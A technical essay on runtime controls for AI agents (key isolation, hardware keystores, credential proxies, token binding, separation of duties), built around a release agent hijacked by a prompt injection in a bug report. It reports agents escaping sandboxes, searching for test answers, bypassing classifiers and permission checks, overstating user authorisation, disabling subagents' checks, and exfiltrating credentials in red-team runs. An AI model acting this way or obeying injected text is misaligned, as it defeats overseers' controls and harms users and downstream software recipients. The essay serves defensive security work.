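# Runtime enforcement boundaries for AI agents: signing-key isolation, static tool policies and behavioural anomaly detection

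## How an agent acts, and where a boundary can stand

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts by calling tools. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output goes to a program that runs the command, sends the email or pays the invoice. Companies now give agents wide permissions. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude, the company's model, enough access to take down an internal service, though that level of access is now routine.

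Runtime enforcement means controls that operate outside the model while it acts and can block actions it attempts. Some keep cryptographic keys out of the agent's reach or stop it from approving its own actions. Others block tools by fixed rules or flag changes in the agent's behaviour. Much of the thinking comes from operating-system security and predates language models by decades, but agents create new problems for it because they may follow instructions in anything they read.

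One example is an agent that prepares releases for an open-source software library. It has four tools. `read_repo` returns files from the project's repository, `run_tests` runs the test suite, `fetch_url` downloads a page or file into the agent's workspace, and `sign_release` creates the digital signature that users' computers check to confirm that a package came from the maintainers. Before each release, the agent reads the project's public issues, where anybody with an account can post a bug report, so the same loop that can call `sign_release` also takes in text from strangers.

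### The loop

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first sends the model a single text containing the operator's instructions, the maintainer's request (say, to prepare and sign version 2.4.1) and each tool's name, description and arguments. The model replies with text. If the reply includes a tool call, a structured request naming a function and its arguments, the harness parses it, runs the function, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

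In a normal release, the model first requests `fetch_url` with the address of the issue list, and the harness downloads the page and pastes it into the model's context. The model then requests `read_repo` and `run_tests`. Once the harness returns a clean test report, the model requests `sign_release` with the path of the finished package. The model only produces strings. The harness carries out each request with its own permissions, so the model never opens a network connection or touches a key.

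The model can only request actions. A prompt instruction never to sign before the tests pass makes an early signing request less likely, but a check in the harness can block the request if the model makes it anyway. Binding checks can also be placed outside the harness. The operating system can deny a process access to a file or socket, a network proxy can refuse a destination, and the remote service can reject a request even if its credentials are valid.

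These places differ a good deal in what they can observe. The harness has access to the tool's name and arguments but not to what happens inside the tool. This makes `run_tests` awkward, because it runs whatever code the test files contain, including code from outside contributors, so one innocuous call can start a program that reads files and opens connections. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, a system that checks agents' tool calls against written policies, concede that their monitor cannot observe computation inside an opaque script. The operating system can stop that script when it tries to open a forbidden file, but it cannot tell which release the maintainer asked for.

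### Instructions from strangers

Everything the model reads reaches it as one stream of text, and no marking in that stream reliably stops the model from treating a sentence in a bug report as an order. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in content that the agent will process, and the agent follows it as if its user had given it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. The release agent could be attacked in the same way through an issue about a failed Windows build, with a paragraph further down that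 directs the agent to download a "corrected" archive and sign that instead.

Tools can carry injections too. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. According to Microsoft's April 2026 post introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, the agent's MCP client first receives a list of tool definitions from a server. The model picks a tool from the descriptions and fills in the arguments, then the client sends the request and the server executes it. The protocol itself does not check, before execution, whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time. The descriptions go straight to the model, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Inspecting a tool once is not enough because, as Anthropic points out, a remotely hosted tool can change after the user has approved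 it.

Norm Hardy described the same underlying weakness in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected area where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a component that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. The release agent is also a confused deputy. The stranger who posted the issue cannot sign anything, but the agent can, so a system that checks only whether the caller may sign will find that the agent has permission and allow the request.

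### Three sources of harm

Anthropic distinguishes harm caused by outside attackers from harm that starts with the user or the model. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. For example, a maintainer with a deadline might tell the release agent to sign even though the tests fail. The model may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineers have watched Claude models escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. They do not expect this risk simply to shrink as models improve, because a more capable model makes fewer obvious errors but is also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

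Evidence from deployment supports them. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In each case the model was trying to complete the user's task, which is reassuring about its motive but less so for anyone whose permission check is broken.

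The categories also overlap. In February 2026, during an internal red-team exercise (a simulated attack), a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One of its set-up steps told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The attacker's instructions came through the user, so a defence based on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect.

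The best argument for controls outside the model is that they do not depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt originates with a user, an attacker or the model's own search for a shortcut. The argument is weaker for `sign_release`, because the agent must be able to use it to do its job.

### Why the model's own resistance is not a boundary

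Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and the training has worked well. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reported an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what failed before. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an earlier model was far weaker on a Gray Swan test. Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7 with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, because its models scored too close to the maximum on the old one to be told apart.

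| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | IPI, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1 | IPI, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | Anthropic |

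The first difficulty is that an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, an attacker with *k* attempts would get through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates, 33.6% and 63%, are lower, presumably because the attack fails in some scenarios however often it is tried and succeeds early in others. Repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success, and posting another issue is free.

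The two rows for Opus 5 show a different problem, which is that a model's score depends on the attacks used to test it. For the September report, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set, and the same model's failure rate within 15 attempts more than doubled. Anthropic warns in its July system card for Opus 5 that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

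It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its injections through search and reinforcement learning and gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, the strongest model in the table above, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced that to 18. Shade succeeded in only 7 scenarios against Sonnet 5 without probes, so the ranking of models depends heavily on the test. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 13 scenarios in July and 27 in September. Part of that rise may come from a change in the set-up, since in the later tests a safety classifier could hand requests to the older Opus 4.8, which had done much worse against Shade in July. An operator's requests have only the older model's resistance to injection if they are handed over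 in the same way.

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not usually know the deployment they are attacking, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Both points apply to a company's private assistant, but they apply less to an open-source project, where an attacker can read the repository, perhaps including the files that configure the agent, and practise on a copy.

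The best result in the model's favour is in browsing, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The same article notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. A model that resists prompt injection may also still comply with malicious requests from its users. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but in coding and computer-use settings without production safeguards it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared.

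Writing the rules into the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow them. Microsoft tested an agent restrained only by written safety instructions on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and recorded a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was internal and Microsoft was introducing its own enforcement toolkit, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A good model and a careful prompt reduce how often an attack reaches the next control, but they cannot limit what happens when one does.

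### What makes a control binding

The requirements for such a ceiling come from operating-system design. Li and colleagues define a reference monitor as a trusted component that cannot be bypassed, which intercepts every security-relevant event in a program and aborts those that violate a policy. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force gave the classical requirements: the monitor must run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

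For the release agent, the monitor always runs only if `sign_release` is the only way to get a signature. If test code can reach the signing service directly, it can bypass even a flawless check on `sign_release`. Tamper-proofing means that the agent can't edit the rules or switch off the check. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (further copies of an agent working under the first) with their permission checks disabled.

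The requirement that an enforcement mechanism be small enough to test exhaustively rules out the language model itself. Experience supports this requirement only in part. Across its products, Anthropic found that hypervisors and system-call filters held up, and that the component that failed was a custom proxy its engineers had built. Hypervisors are not small programs, but years of attacks on them seem to have provided some of the assurance that Anderson expected from analysis.

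A monitor also does two jobs that engineers often separate. One part decides whether policy permits an action, and another, the enforcement point, allows or blocks it. The decision can come from a fixed rule, a person, a second model or a statistical score, and can be made on another machine, but enforcement has to happen on the path of the action itself. Both parts have to work, because a correct decision that isn't enforced is only recorded in a log, and a reliable enforcement point will still let the wrong package be signed if the decision is bad.

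Li and colleagues, following the computer scientist Fred Schneider, say that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up at a definite step. Such a monitor can refuse a signature because the agent hasn't run the tests first, but not because the agent will later forget to publish the changelog. Their own system judges obligations like publishing the changelog only when the run ends.

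### Keys and tokens

What an attacker gains from a breach depends on the kind of secret the agent can reach. A signing key is the private half of a cryptographic pair, and anyone with a copy can produce signatures that others accept as proof of origin. Verification needs only the public half, so a thief can sign on his own machine without contacting the owner, and the copy stays useful until every verifier stops trusting the key. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. A thief can use it only by sending requests to that service, which can log them, and the owner can cancel the key in one place.

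A short-lived token is narrower still, because a service issues it for one session, often for only a few operations, and it expires automatically. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, while the virtual machine that runs the agent's code receives a session token with reduced permissions that Anthropic can revoke separately. Even a five-minute token lasts long enough for an agent to request a signature it shouldn't.

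### One signing request

Suppose the injected issue has worked. The agent has downloaded the attacker's archive, named it like the real package, and requested `sign_release` on it.

A network control could have intervened first, at the download. A proxy that allows only the project's code host would have blocked a download from any other address. It would not have blocked an archive attached to the issue itself, because that file would have come from the approved host.

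In the harness, a fixed policy rule can require a successful test run before any signature and restrict signing to files in the build directory. The test requirement doesn't stop this attack, because the tests passed on the genuine code. The directory restriction stops it if the archive is still in the download folder, but not if an earlier step copied the archive over the real build. A detector with a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour might flag the unusual download just before signing, but this helps only if the harness holds the request until the score arrives. A person or second model checking the request against the maintainer's intent would see a request to sign version 2.4.1 and a file with that name, which appear to match.

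The operating system allows this call because `sign_release` is the permitted route. It blocks the other routes, so code started by `run_tests` cannot read a key file or contact the signing service directly.

The request then reaches the service that holds the key, perhaps in a hardware keystore, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. The attacker therefore cannot copy the key and sign files elsewhere. But the keystore receives only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which doesn't show whether an archive is malicious. The service will sign a malicious archive unless it already has the expected hash to compare against.

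## Keeping signing keys out of the agent's reach

Supporters of key isolation claim that a command to read a secret will always fail if the secret was never in the agent's environment. Such a claim is unusual in AI security because it is not probabilistic.

In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's engineers say a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They name two controls that hold in this situation: a file boundary that puts `~/.aws`, the folder where Amazon's command-line tools keep cloud access keys, out of reach, and a network rule that blocks the upload.

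These 25 runs of one prompt show how completely the model layer can fail once a request looks legitimate, but they are little evidence of how often phishing works in general. When the team shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the text might now cause a leak without any phishing. The team added a canary string, a marker that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

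Claude Cowork, the desktop agent, protects credentials by limiting which files the agent's code can open. The code runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, file system and process list. On the user's computer, it can open only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store, which the code cannot open.

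Anthropic has since moved some components out of the virtual machine. In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside it, so the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. The loop now runs on the host, as do local MCP servers, which are tool programs that users install themselves. Anthropic considers moving the loop a minor change for security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent executes. However, the virtual machine cannot stop a local MCP server on the host from reading a credential and returning it to the model. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

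### The OpenClaw leaks

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer, with access to messaging apps, email and the command line. In early 2026, private keys leaked from machines running it in two unrelated ways.

The cybersecurity company Hudson Rock found an infection in which an infostealer, malware that copies valuable files off a computer, had taken a user's OpenClaw configuration. `device.json` contained, in readable text, the device's private key, which OpenClaw uses for pairing and signing, so a thief could sign messages as the victim's machine. `openclaw.json` contained a gateway token that would let the thief connect to the victim's agent if its port was open to the internet. The malware had no module built for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since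 2018, and that a general routine had collected files with promising extensions and folder names.

The other route was to manipulate the model. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* recounts how Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra.AI, emailed a prompt injection to an inbox linked to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the machine. This was a researcher's demonstration, unlike the Hudson Rock case, which involved a real victim.

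Later accounts have conflated the two. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a paper from Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) write that OpenClaw lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes, but the news report they cite is about the infostealer. The error barely weakens their argument, because malware and email injection can both take a key from a readable file, and neither can if the file doesn't exist.

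The gateway token is harder to protect this way, because OpenClaw's client has to present the token itself, not a signature made with it. Users can undo any isolation by handing secrets over. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga*, from a security vendor, counts more than 127 OpenClaw skills (add-on packages) that ask for private keys or passwords, including cryptocurrency wallet keys and password managers' master passwords. OpenClaw loads these secrets straight into the agent's runtime.

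### Where a key can live

What an agent with a shell can read depends on where the key is when the agent asks for a signature or sends a request. The table covers the case where an attacker controls the release agent and can run any command its account permits.

| Where the key lives | What the agent's shell can read | What the attacker keeps after the operator stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file or environment variable | The key, with one command | A working copy of the key |
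| Software vault that hands the key over at call time | The key, if the shell can read the memory of the program that fetched it | A working copy, if he got that far |
| Injection into an isolated container | Normally nothing; the key, if the shell gains enough privilege to read the container's memory | A working copy, if he got that far |
| Credential broker outside the agent's environment | Replies from the services behind the broker | Whatever data the replies contained |
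| Hardware keystore | Identifiers and finished signatures | The signatures already made |

A signing key stored in a plaintext file or environment variable is easy to steal because the tools an agent calls usually have the same read permissions as the agent. An attacker can get the key by asking the agent to print the file or list the environment variables, without exploiting a software flaw.

A software vault such as HashiCorp Vault keeps the key behind an interface instead of in configuration files. But when a tool needs the key, the vault sends it to the MCP server, which holds it in memory during the call. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a dump of the container's memory recovers the key. If the vault runs on the agent's own host, the agent may also find the login that the server uses and request the key from the vault directly. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says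 in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* that a vault placed there has only moved the secret.

Injecting the signing key into an isolated container at run time leaves fewer ways to read it. The key is never written to disk, and Linux features such as Landlock and seccomp restrict which files and system calls the code in the container can use. Ordinary shell commands therefore can't find the key, but a sufficiently privileged process can still read it from memory.

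Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no software-only design can remove the exposure, because the raw key is always in some program's memory. A credential broker also holds the key in memory, but it can run on a machine that the agent cannot log in to. Against the agent alone, a well-separated broker should protect a key about as well as a hardware device does. The device adds protection against an intruder who takes over the broker's machine, which is worth paying for when thousands of computers trust the key.

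### A PKCS#11 signing call

PKCS#11 is the common programming interface for hardware keystores, such as rack-mounted security modules, smart cards and the TPM chips built into many computers. When `sign_release` uses such a device, it produces each signature in the following steps.

1. Before any release, the operator generates the key pair inside the device and publishes the public half.
2. The signing service, which runs outside the agent's process, loads the device's PKCS#11 library, opens a session and looks up the key. The library returns a handle, an integer that refers to the key within this session and means nothing outside it.
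3. The agent requests a signature on the finished package. In Sambrook and Sovio's implementation it names the key by a random identifier, which the service translates into the handle, so the agent doesn't see even the handle.
4. The service computes the package's hash and asks the device to sign it with the key behind that handle. The PKCS#11 function for this is `C_Sign`.
5. The device calculates the signature internally and returns only the signature, which the service passes back to the agent.

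An injected instruction can no longer make the agent print the private key. The agent can still print the key's identifier, but the identifier is useless on an attacker's own computer because the key isn't there. The operator can also import an existing key as non-exportable. Sambrook and Sovio give the stronger guarantee only to keys generated on the device, presumably because copies of an imported key may exist elsewhere.

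An opaque handle doesn't prove that the key is held in hardware. SoftHSM, the emulator on which Sambrook and Sovio ran most of their evaluation, has the same interface as a hardware device but keeps the keys in software. They switched to a real device by changing one library path. That is convenient for developers, but a production system can also run on the emulator by mistake without any visible change in how signing works.

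An RSA signature took about 1 millisecond on the emulator and 341 milliseconds on a real TPM from the chipmaker Infineon. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, nearly all because the agents' session permissions expired while their requests were queued. A project that publishes a release every few weeks won't notice the delay, but a company whose coding agents sign every commit might need several TPMs or a faster one.

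### Brokers for services that want the secret itself

A keystore doesn't help when a service must receive the secret itself. For example, the release agent may have to upload the signed package to a registry that accepts only a static API key. Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep the key out of the agent for such services.

In its deployment guide for Claude Code, Anthropic recommends routing the agent's requests through a proxy outside its environment. The agent sends its upload request without a key. The proxy checks the destination against a list of permitted addresses, adds the key and forwards the request to the registry. The agent gets the registry's reply but never the key. The proxy also gives the operator one place to store credentials and one log of their use.

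Encryption complicates the second step. Most services use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, and a proxy that only relays encrypted traffic cannot read it or add a key to it. Anthropic describes two ways around this. The operator can give the agent a custom tool, such as one that passes Git commands to a program on the host, which then logs in to the remote repository. Or the proxy can decrypt the traffic, insert the key and encrypt it again, which requires installing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there accept it. The second method works for any web service without a new tool for each, but the operator has to manage certificates, and the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

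The agent's programs also have to use the proxy. Many tools follow the environment variables that name one, but some, such as the default `fetch()` function in Node.js, ignore them. This is harmless if the agent's container has no network connection except a socket to the proxy, because attempts to connect directly then fail. If direct connections still work, the operator may wrongly believe that all traffic passes through the proxy.

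These designs are still far from universal. VentureBeat reports that in most production deployments the agent carries its authentication tokens as it calls tools. The same article describes MCP tunnels, then in research preview for Anthropic's Managed Agents service. They connect an agent to a company's private MCP servers through a gateway inside the company's network. The gateway makes only outbound connections, and no credentials pass through the agent.

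A broker can make it harder to trace an action to a particular agent. Thakker warns that if agents share one credential behind a proxy, they all look identical in the service's logs. After a suspicious upload, the registry's operator would know that an agent did it but not whose. He prefers a proxy that verifies which agent is calling, obtains a short-lived credential limited to that call, and attaches it to the outgoing request.

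### Exchanging and binding tokens

Programs usually obtain such a credential through token exchange, an extension to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people authorise one program to use another service on their behalf without giving it their password. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the exchange as a single request to an authorisation server. The caller submits a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf it is asking, and may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. It can also name the target service and the permissions it wants. If policy allows, the server replies with a new token for that target. In the RFC's example, a front-end service exchanges the token it received from a user for one that works at a single back-end address and expires after 60 seconds.

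For the release agent, the broker could hold the maintainer's token and exchange it for one that permits an upload to the registry. If the exchange uses what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, the new token identifies only the maintainer, so the registry cannot detect that an agent made the request. Under delegation, the token names the maintainer as its subject and the agent in a separate `act` field. If one agent passes work to another, these fields can be nested to record the chain, but the registry may use only the subject and the current actor to decide whether to allow the request.

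Thakker would rule out impersonation, because an agent that uses a person's login can reach everything that person can. He wants an agent working for someone to be able to do only what both the agent and that person are allowed to do. The `act` field gives a service the names it needs to apply that rule, but the service still has to apply it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, McGuinness (2026) complains that existing specifications provide the parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

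Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging a token leaves the original valid unless it is limited to one use, and that revoking one of the two does not automatically revoke the other. The new token therefore reduces the damage from a leak only if the agent cannot reach the old one. The same applies to refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Thakker considers a refresh token in the agent's environment equivalent to a long-lived secret. Limiting access tokens to five minutes gives little protection if the refresh token is stored in the same folder.

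Even a 60-second token is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, addresses this with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a fresh proof signed with the private key, which a thief who has only the token cannot produce. The proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), its address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the signature and compares these values with the request that arrived.

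The private key also needs protection, because an infostealer can take both the key and the token if they are stored in files side by side. Keeping the key in a device that doesn't allow it to be exported makes theft much harder. However, Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running in the client can still use the device to create valid proofs while the client is online, and that these proofs can be used from another computer. The code can also create proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the server requires each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value it has supplied.

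A DPoP proof covers the request's method and its address without the query string, but not the body or other headers. An MCP client that calls a remote server normally sends every tool call to one address as a POST request, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. A proof made for a call that lists files would therefore also match a call that publishes a package. Anyone able to alter the request in transit could replace the arguments without invalidating the proof.

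Fett and colleagues left the request body out of the proof because it is difficult to put web requests into one standard form that both sides can sign and check. They rely on TLS to prevent tampering, and allow implementers to add fields to the proof. That is reasonable for most web applications but worth reconsidering for agents, because a broker that decrypts traffic to insert credentials has access to the body at a point where TLS no longer protects it. An operator who wants the proof to cover tool arguments has to add a hash of them, and the receiving service has to check it.

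### Ways around the mediated path

A signing key stored in secure hardware can still be used in ways that bypass a project's checks. Git can sign commits through OpenSSH, and OpenSSH can use a key in a hardware device once the operator adds one line to its configuration. An ordinary `git commit` then produces a signature from the device. Sambrook and Sovio present this as a convenience for human developers, but warn that it skips all the checks in their signing service because OpenSSH accesses the device directly.

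If the release agent's key is available on that route, any code with a shell on the machine may be able to obtain signatures, including a test file from an outside contributor that `run_tests` executes. The private key is still safe inside the device, but that does not protect people who install what it signs. Sambrook and Sovio propose giving human tools and the agent separate keys, or at least separate slots with different PINs, and keeping the OpenSSH configuration off any host the agent can reach.

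The prototype's commit-signing tool signs a summary made from the project's files and the commit message, but leaves out the parent commit and timestamps that a real Git commit contains. Git cannot verify the result as an ordinary commit signature without further work. Developers in a hurry might therefore be tempted to share the key with the agent and use Git's native signing, which already produces signatures that Git accepts.

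Secrets also get into the agent's environment through ordinary files. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, and suggests removing them or copying over only the source files that the agent needs. A broker protects only the copy of the API key that it holds, so the agent could still read one that a developer pasted into a `.env` settings file and forgot about.

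The host can also be compromised. Kaspersky describes malicious OpenClaw skills that led users to install an infostealer, which took macOS Keychain data, browser passwords and cloud credentials. Cowork's design keeps the keychain away from code inside the virtual machine, but doesn't protect it from malware that a user installs on the host.

### A signer that answers any valid request

The main objection to key isolation is that many attackers need only a signature, and the agent can request one. Sambrook and Sovio, who built a system around hardware isolation, write that moving the key into a device changes the attacker's task from reading the key to getting the agent to use it. In their tests, injected agents still obtained signatures on the wrong files when they protected only the key.

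A broker can also keep credentials away from an agent without preventing their misuse. Thakker describes a proxy that attaches credentials to any request from the agent as a confused deputy. If the cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise had been behind such a proxy, Claude could not have sent them to an outside server. But the prompt could still have contained an instruction to copy a customer database into a public storage folder, and the proxy would have attached the credentials to that request.

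Isolation is still worth having because an attacker who controls the agent but cannot copy the key has to send each request through a service that can log it, limit the number of signatures and shut off access. The owner cannot watch or stop a thief who signs with a stolen key on his own machine. For an API key, isolation may confine an incident to one session. It helps less with a release key, since one malicious package can reach thousands of computers within hours.

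Some designs put the secrets and the decision about their use in the same place. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone will ever build an agent that cannot be persuaded to give up its secrets. They include Alan Karp's proposal for an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program with no AI in it that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. In the most restrictive version, all of the agent's communication passes through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests. The proposal is only a candidate for prototyping, and they acknowledge that defining the enforcer's policies is hard.

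## Preventing an agent from authorising its own actions

A signing service that protects its key still has to distinguish wanted requests from unwanted ones, and it cannot rely on the agent to do this. Accountants have long handled this problem through separation of duties, under which the clerk who enters an invoice may not also approve its payment. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that applies the same rule to agents that extend their own software. An agent can edit a Makefile, the script that specifies how to build a program, but only a person can approve the result. The approval is a hash of the bytes that person read, so it lapses as soon as anyone changes the file.

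Under this rule, an agent may not approve its own proposals, widen its own permissions or edit the record of approvals, since changing an entry from "pending" to "approved" would have the same effect as approving the proposal. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent can plan, write code and suggest repairs, but cannot edit the ledger of completed obligations, supply its own test results or declare the job finished.

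Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, turn the rule into a test. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that then runs. They compare this with logins, where a password and a one-time code normally count as two factors but count as only one against a phishing page that collects both.

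### How agents come to approve themselves

An agent can most easily authorise its own actions when the approval function is on its tool list. If a developer builds an MCP server with both `sign_release` and `approve_pending`, the agent can call either one, and an attacker who injects instructions into an issue only has to tell the agent to call them in the right order.

Approval by chat has the same flaw, though it is harder to see. Kodathala and colleagues recount three cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study. In one, an outsider changed his Discord display name to the owner's and opened a private channel, and the agent deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In another, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but the outsider who wanted the reset gave both confirmations. In the third, two agents rightly distrusted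 a suspicious email, but they checked with the owner through the account that might have been compromised.

Many agent frameworks run the approval function inside the agent's own process. Kodathala and colleagues count this as a failure by construction and don't measure it, because they assume an attacker who controls everything in that process. That assumption is harsh for an agent whose tools only look things up, but fair for the release agent, because `run_tests` executes code from strangers.

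Even requiring approval from a passkey on the user's phone can fail if no passkey has been registered yet, because the agent may register its own and approve its requests with valid signatures. Kodathala and colleagues prevent this by requiring a one-time enrolment code, sent to the user through a channel outside the agent.

A coding agent often reads its permissions from a settings file in the project folder, where it also edits files as part of its job, so it may be able to change its own permissions. Approving the file once doesn't help if the approval remains valid after the contents change. Sambrook and Sovio cite a flaw in the code editor Cursor, which identified an approved MCP configuration by its name, so an attacker could substitute a malicious command after approval. Tying the approval to a hash of the configuration would have invalidated it when the command changed.

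Finally, the same identity may be able to both propose and authorise an action. For example, maintainers might require a review for every change to the main branch, but give the release agent administrator rights because some releases can't wait for a reviewer. The agent can then propose a change to the build script and apply it without forging an approval.

### What six cyber agencies advise on privilege

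*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint advice that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, covers this last case. It calls privilege a key concern because an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The six agencies are the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

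Their example is a hypothetical procurement agent that manages approvals and writes to vendors. To reduce friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of its permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions ran under a trusted identity.

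The agencies recommend that developers prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and that every delegation have an expiry timer and a record of the chain of grants. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. High-impact actions should use credentials issued just in time, with a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that is out of date.

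To protect the record, agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover the whole file system.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners offer these as best practices, without reporting any tests or costs. For actions of moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents, but this separates duties only if the approving agents haven't read the same poisoned text. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, if followed strictly, rules out letting an agent sign releases.

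### Separate tools for the operator and the agent

Sambrook and Sovio split the tools of their signing service into two sets. The agent can list keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures on files, commits and emails. The operator's side can open a session, record the user's request, register an expected hash and approve a waiting request. The agent's tool list omits the operator's tools, so an agent that receives an injected instruction to approve a signature has no tool for doing so.

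Leaving a tool off the list is enough if the agent can act only through the tools on that list. But the release agent can start code with `run_tests`, and that code could try to contact the operator's interface directly. The interface would therefore also need to have its own login and run where the test code cannot reach it.

The split is part of a stack of five layers:

1. The operator registers the agent and the signing service, each with a cryptographic identity, and sets a ceiling on the tools the agent may use.
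2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session. Its encrypted token contains the user's exact words, an expiry time and a signing quota.
3. Fixed rules check the tool, the quota, any registered hash and whether the agent has read outside content.
4. A model judge compares the request with the user's words, and unclear cases go to a person.
5. A hardware keystore makes the signature.

The service stores the user's words before the agent reads anything, and the agent cannot change them afterwards. Sambrook and Sovio made 80 direct attacks on this session layer, all of which failed. They tried to replay an old handshake, alter the token, overwrite the user's request and sign beyond the quota.

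In the tests, each session allowed 15 signatures and lasted 300 seconds. Such a quota limits an attacker who wants to sign thousands of emails, but not one who only needs to sign one malicious release.

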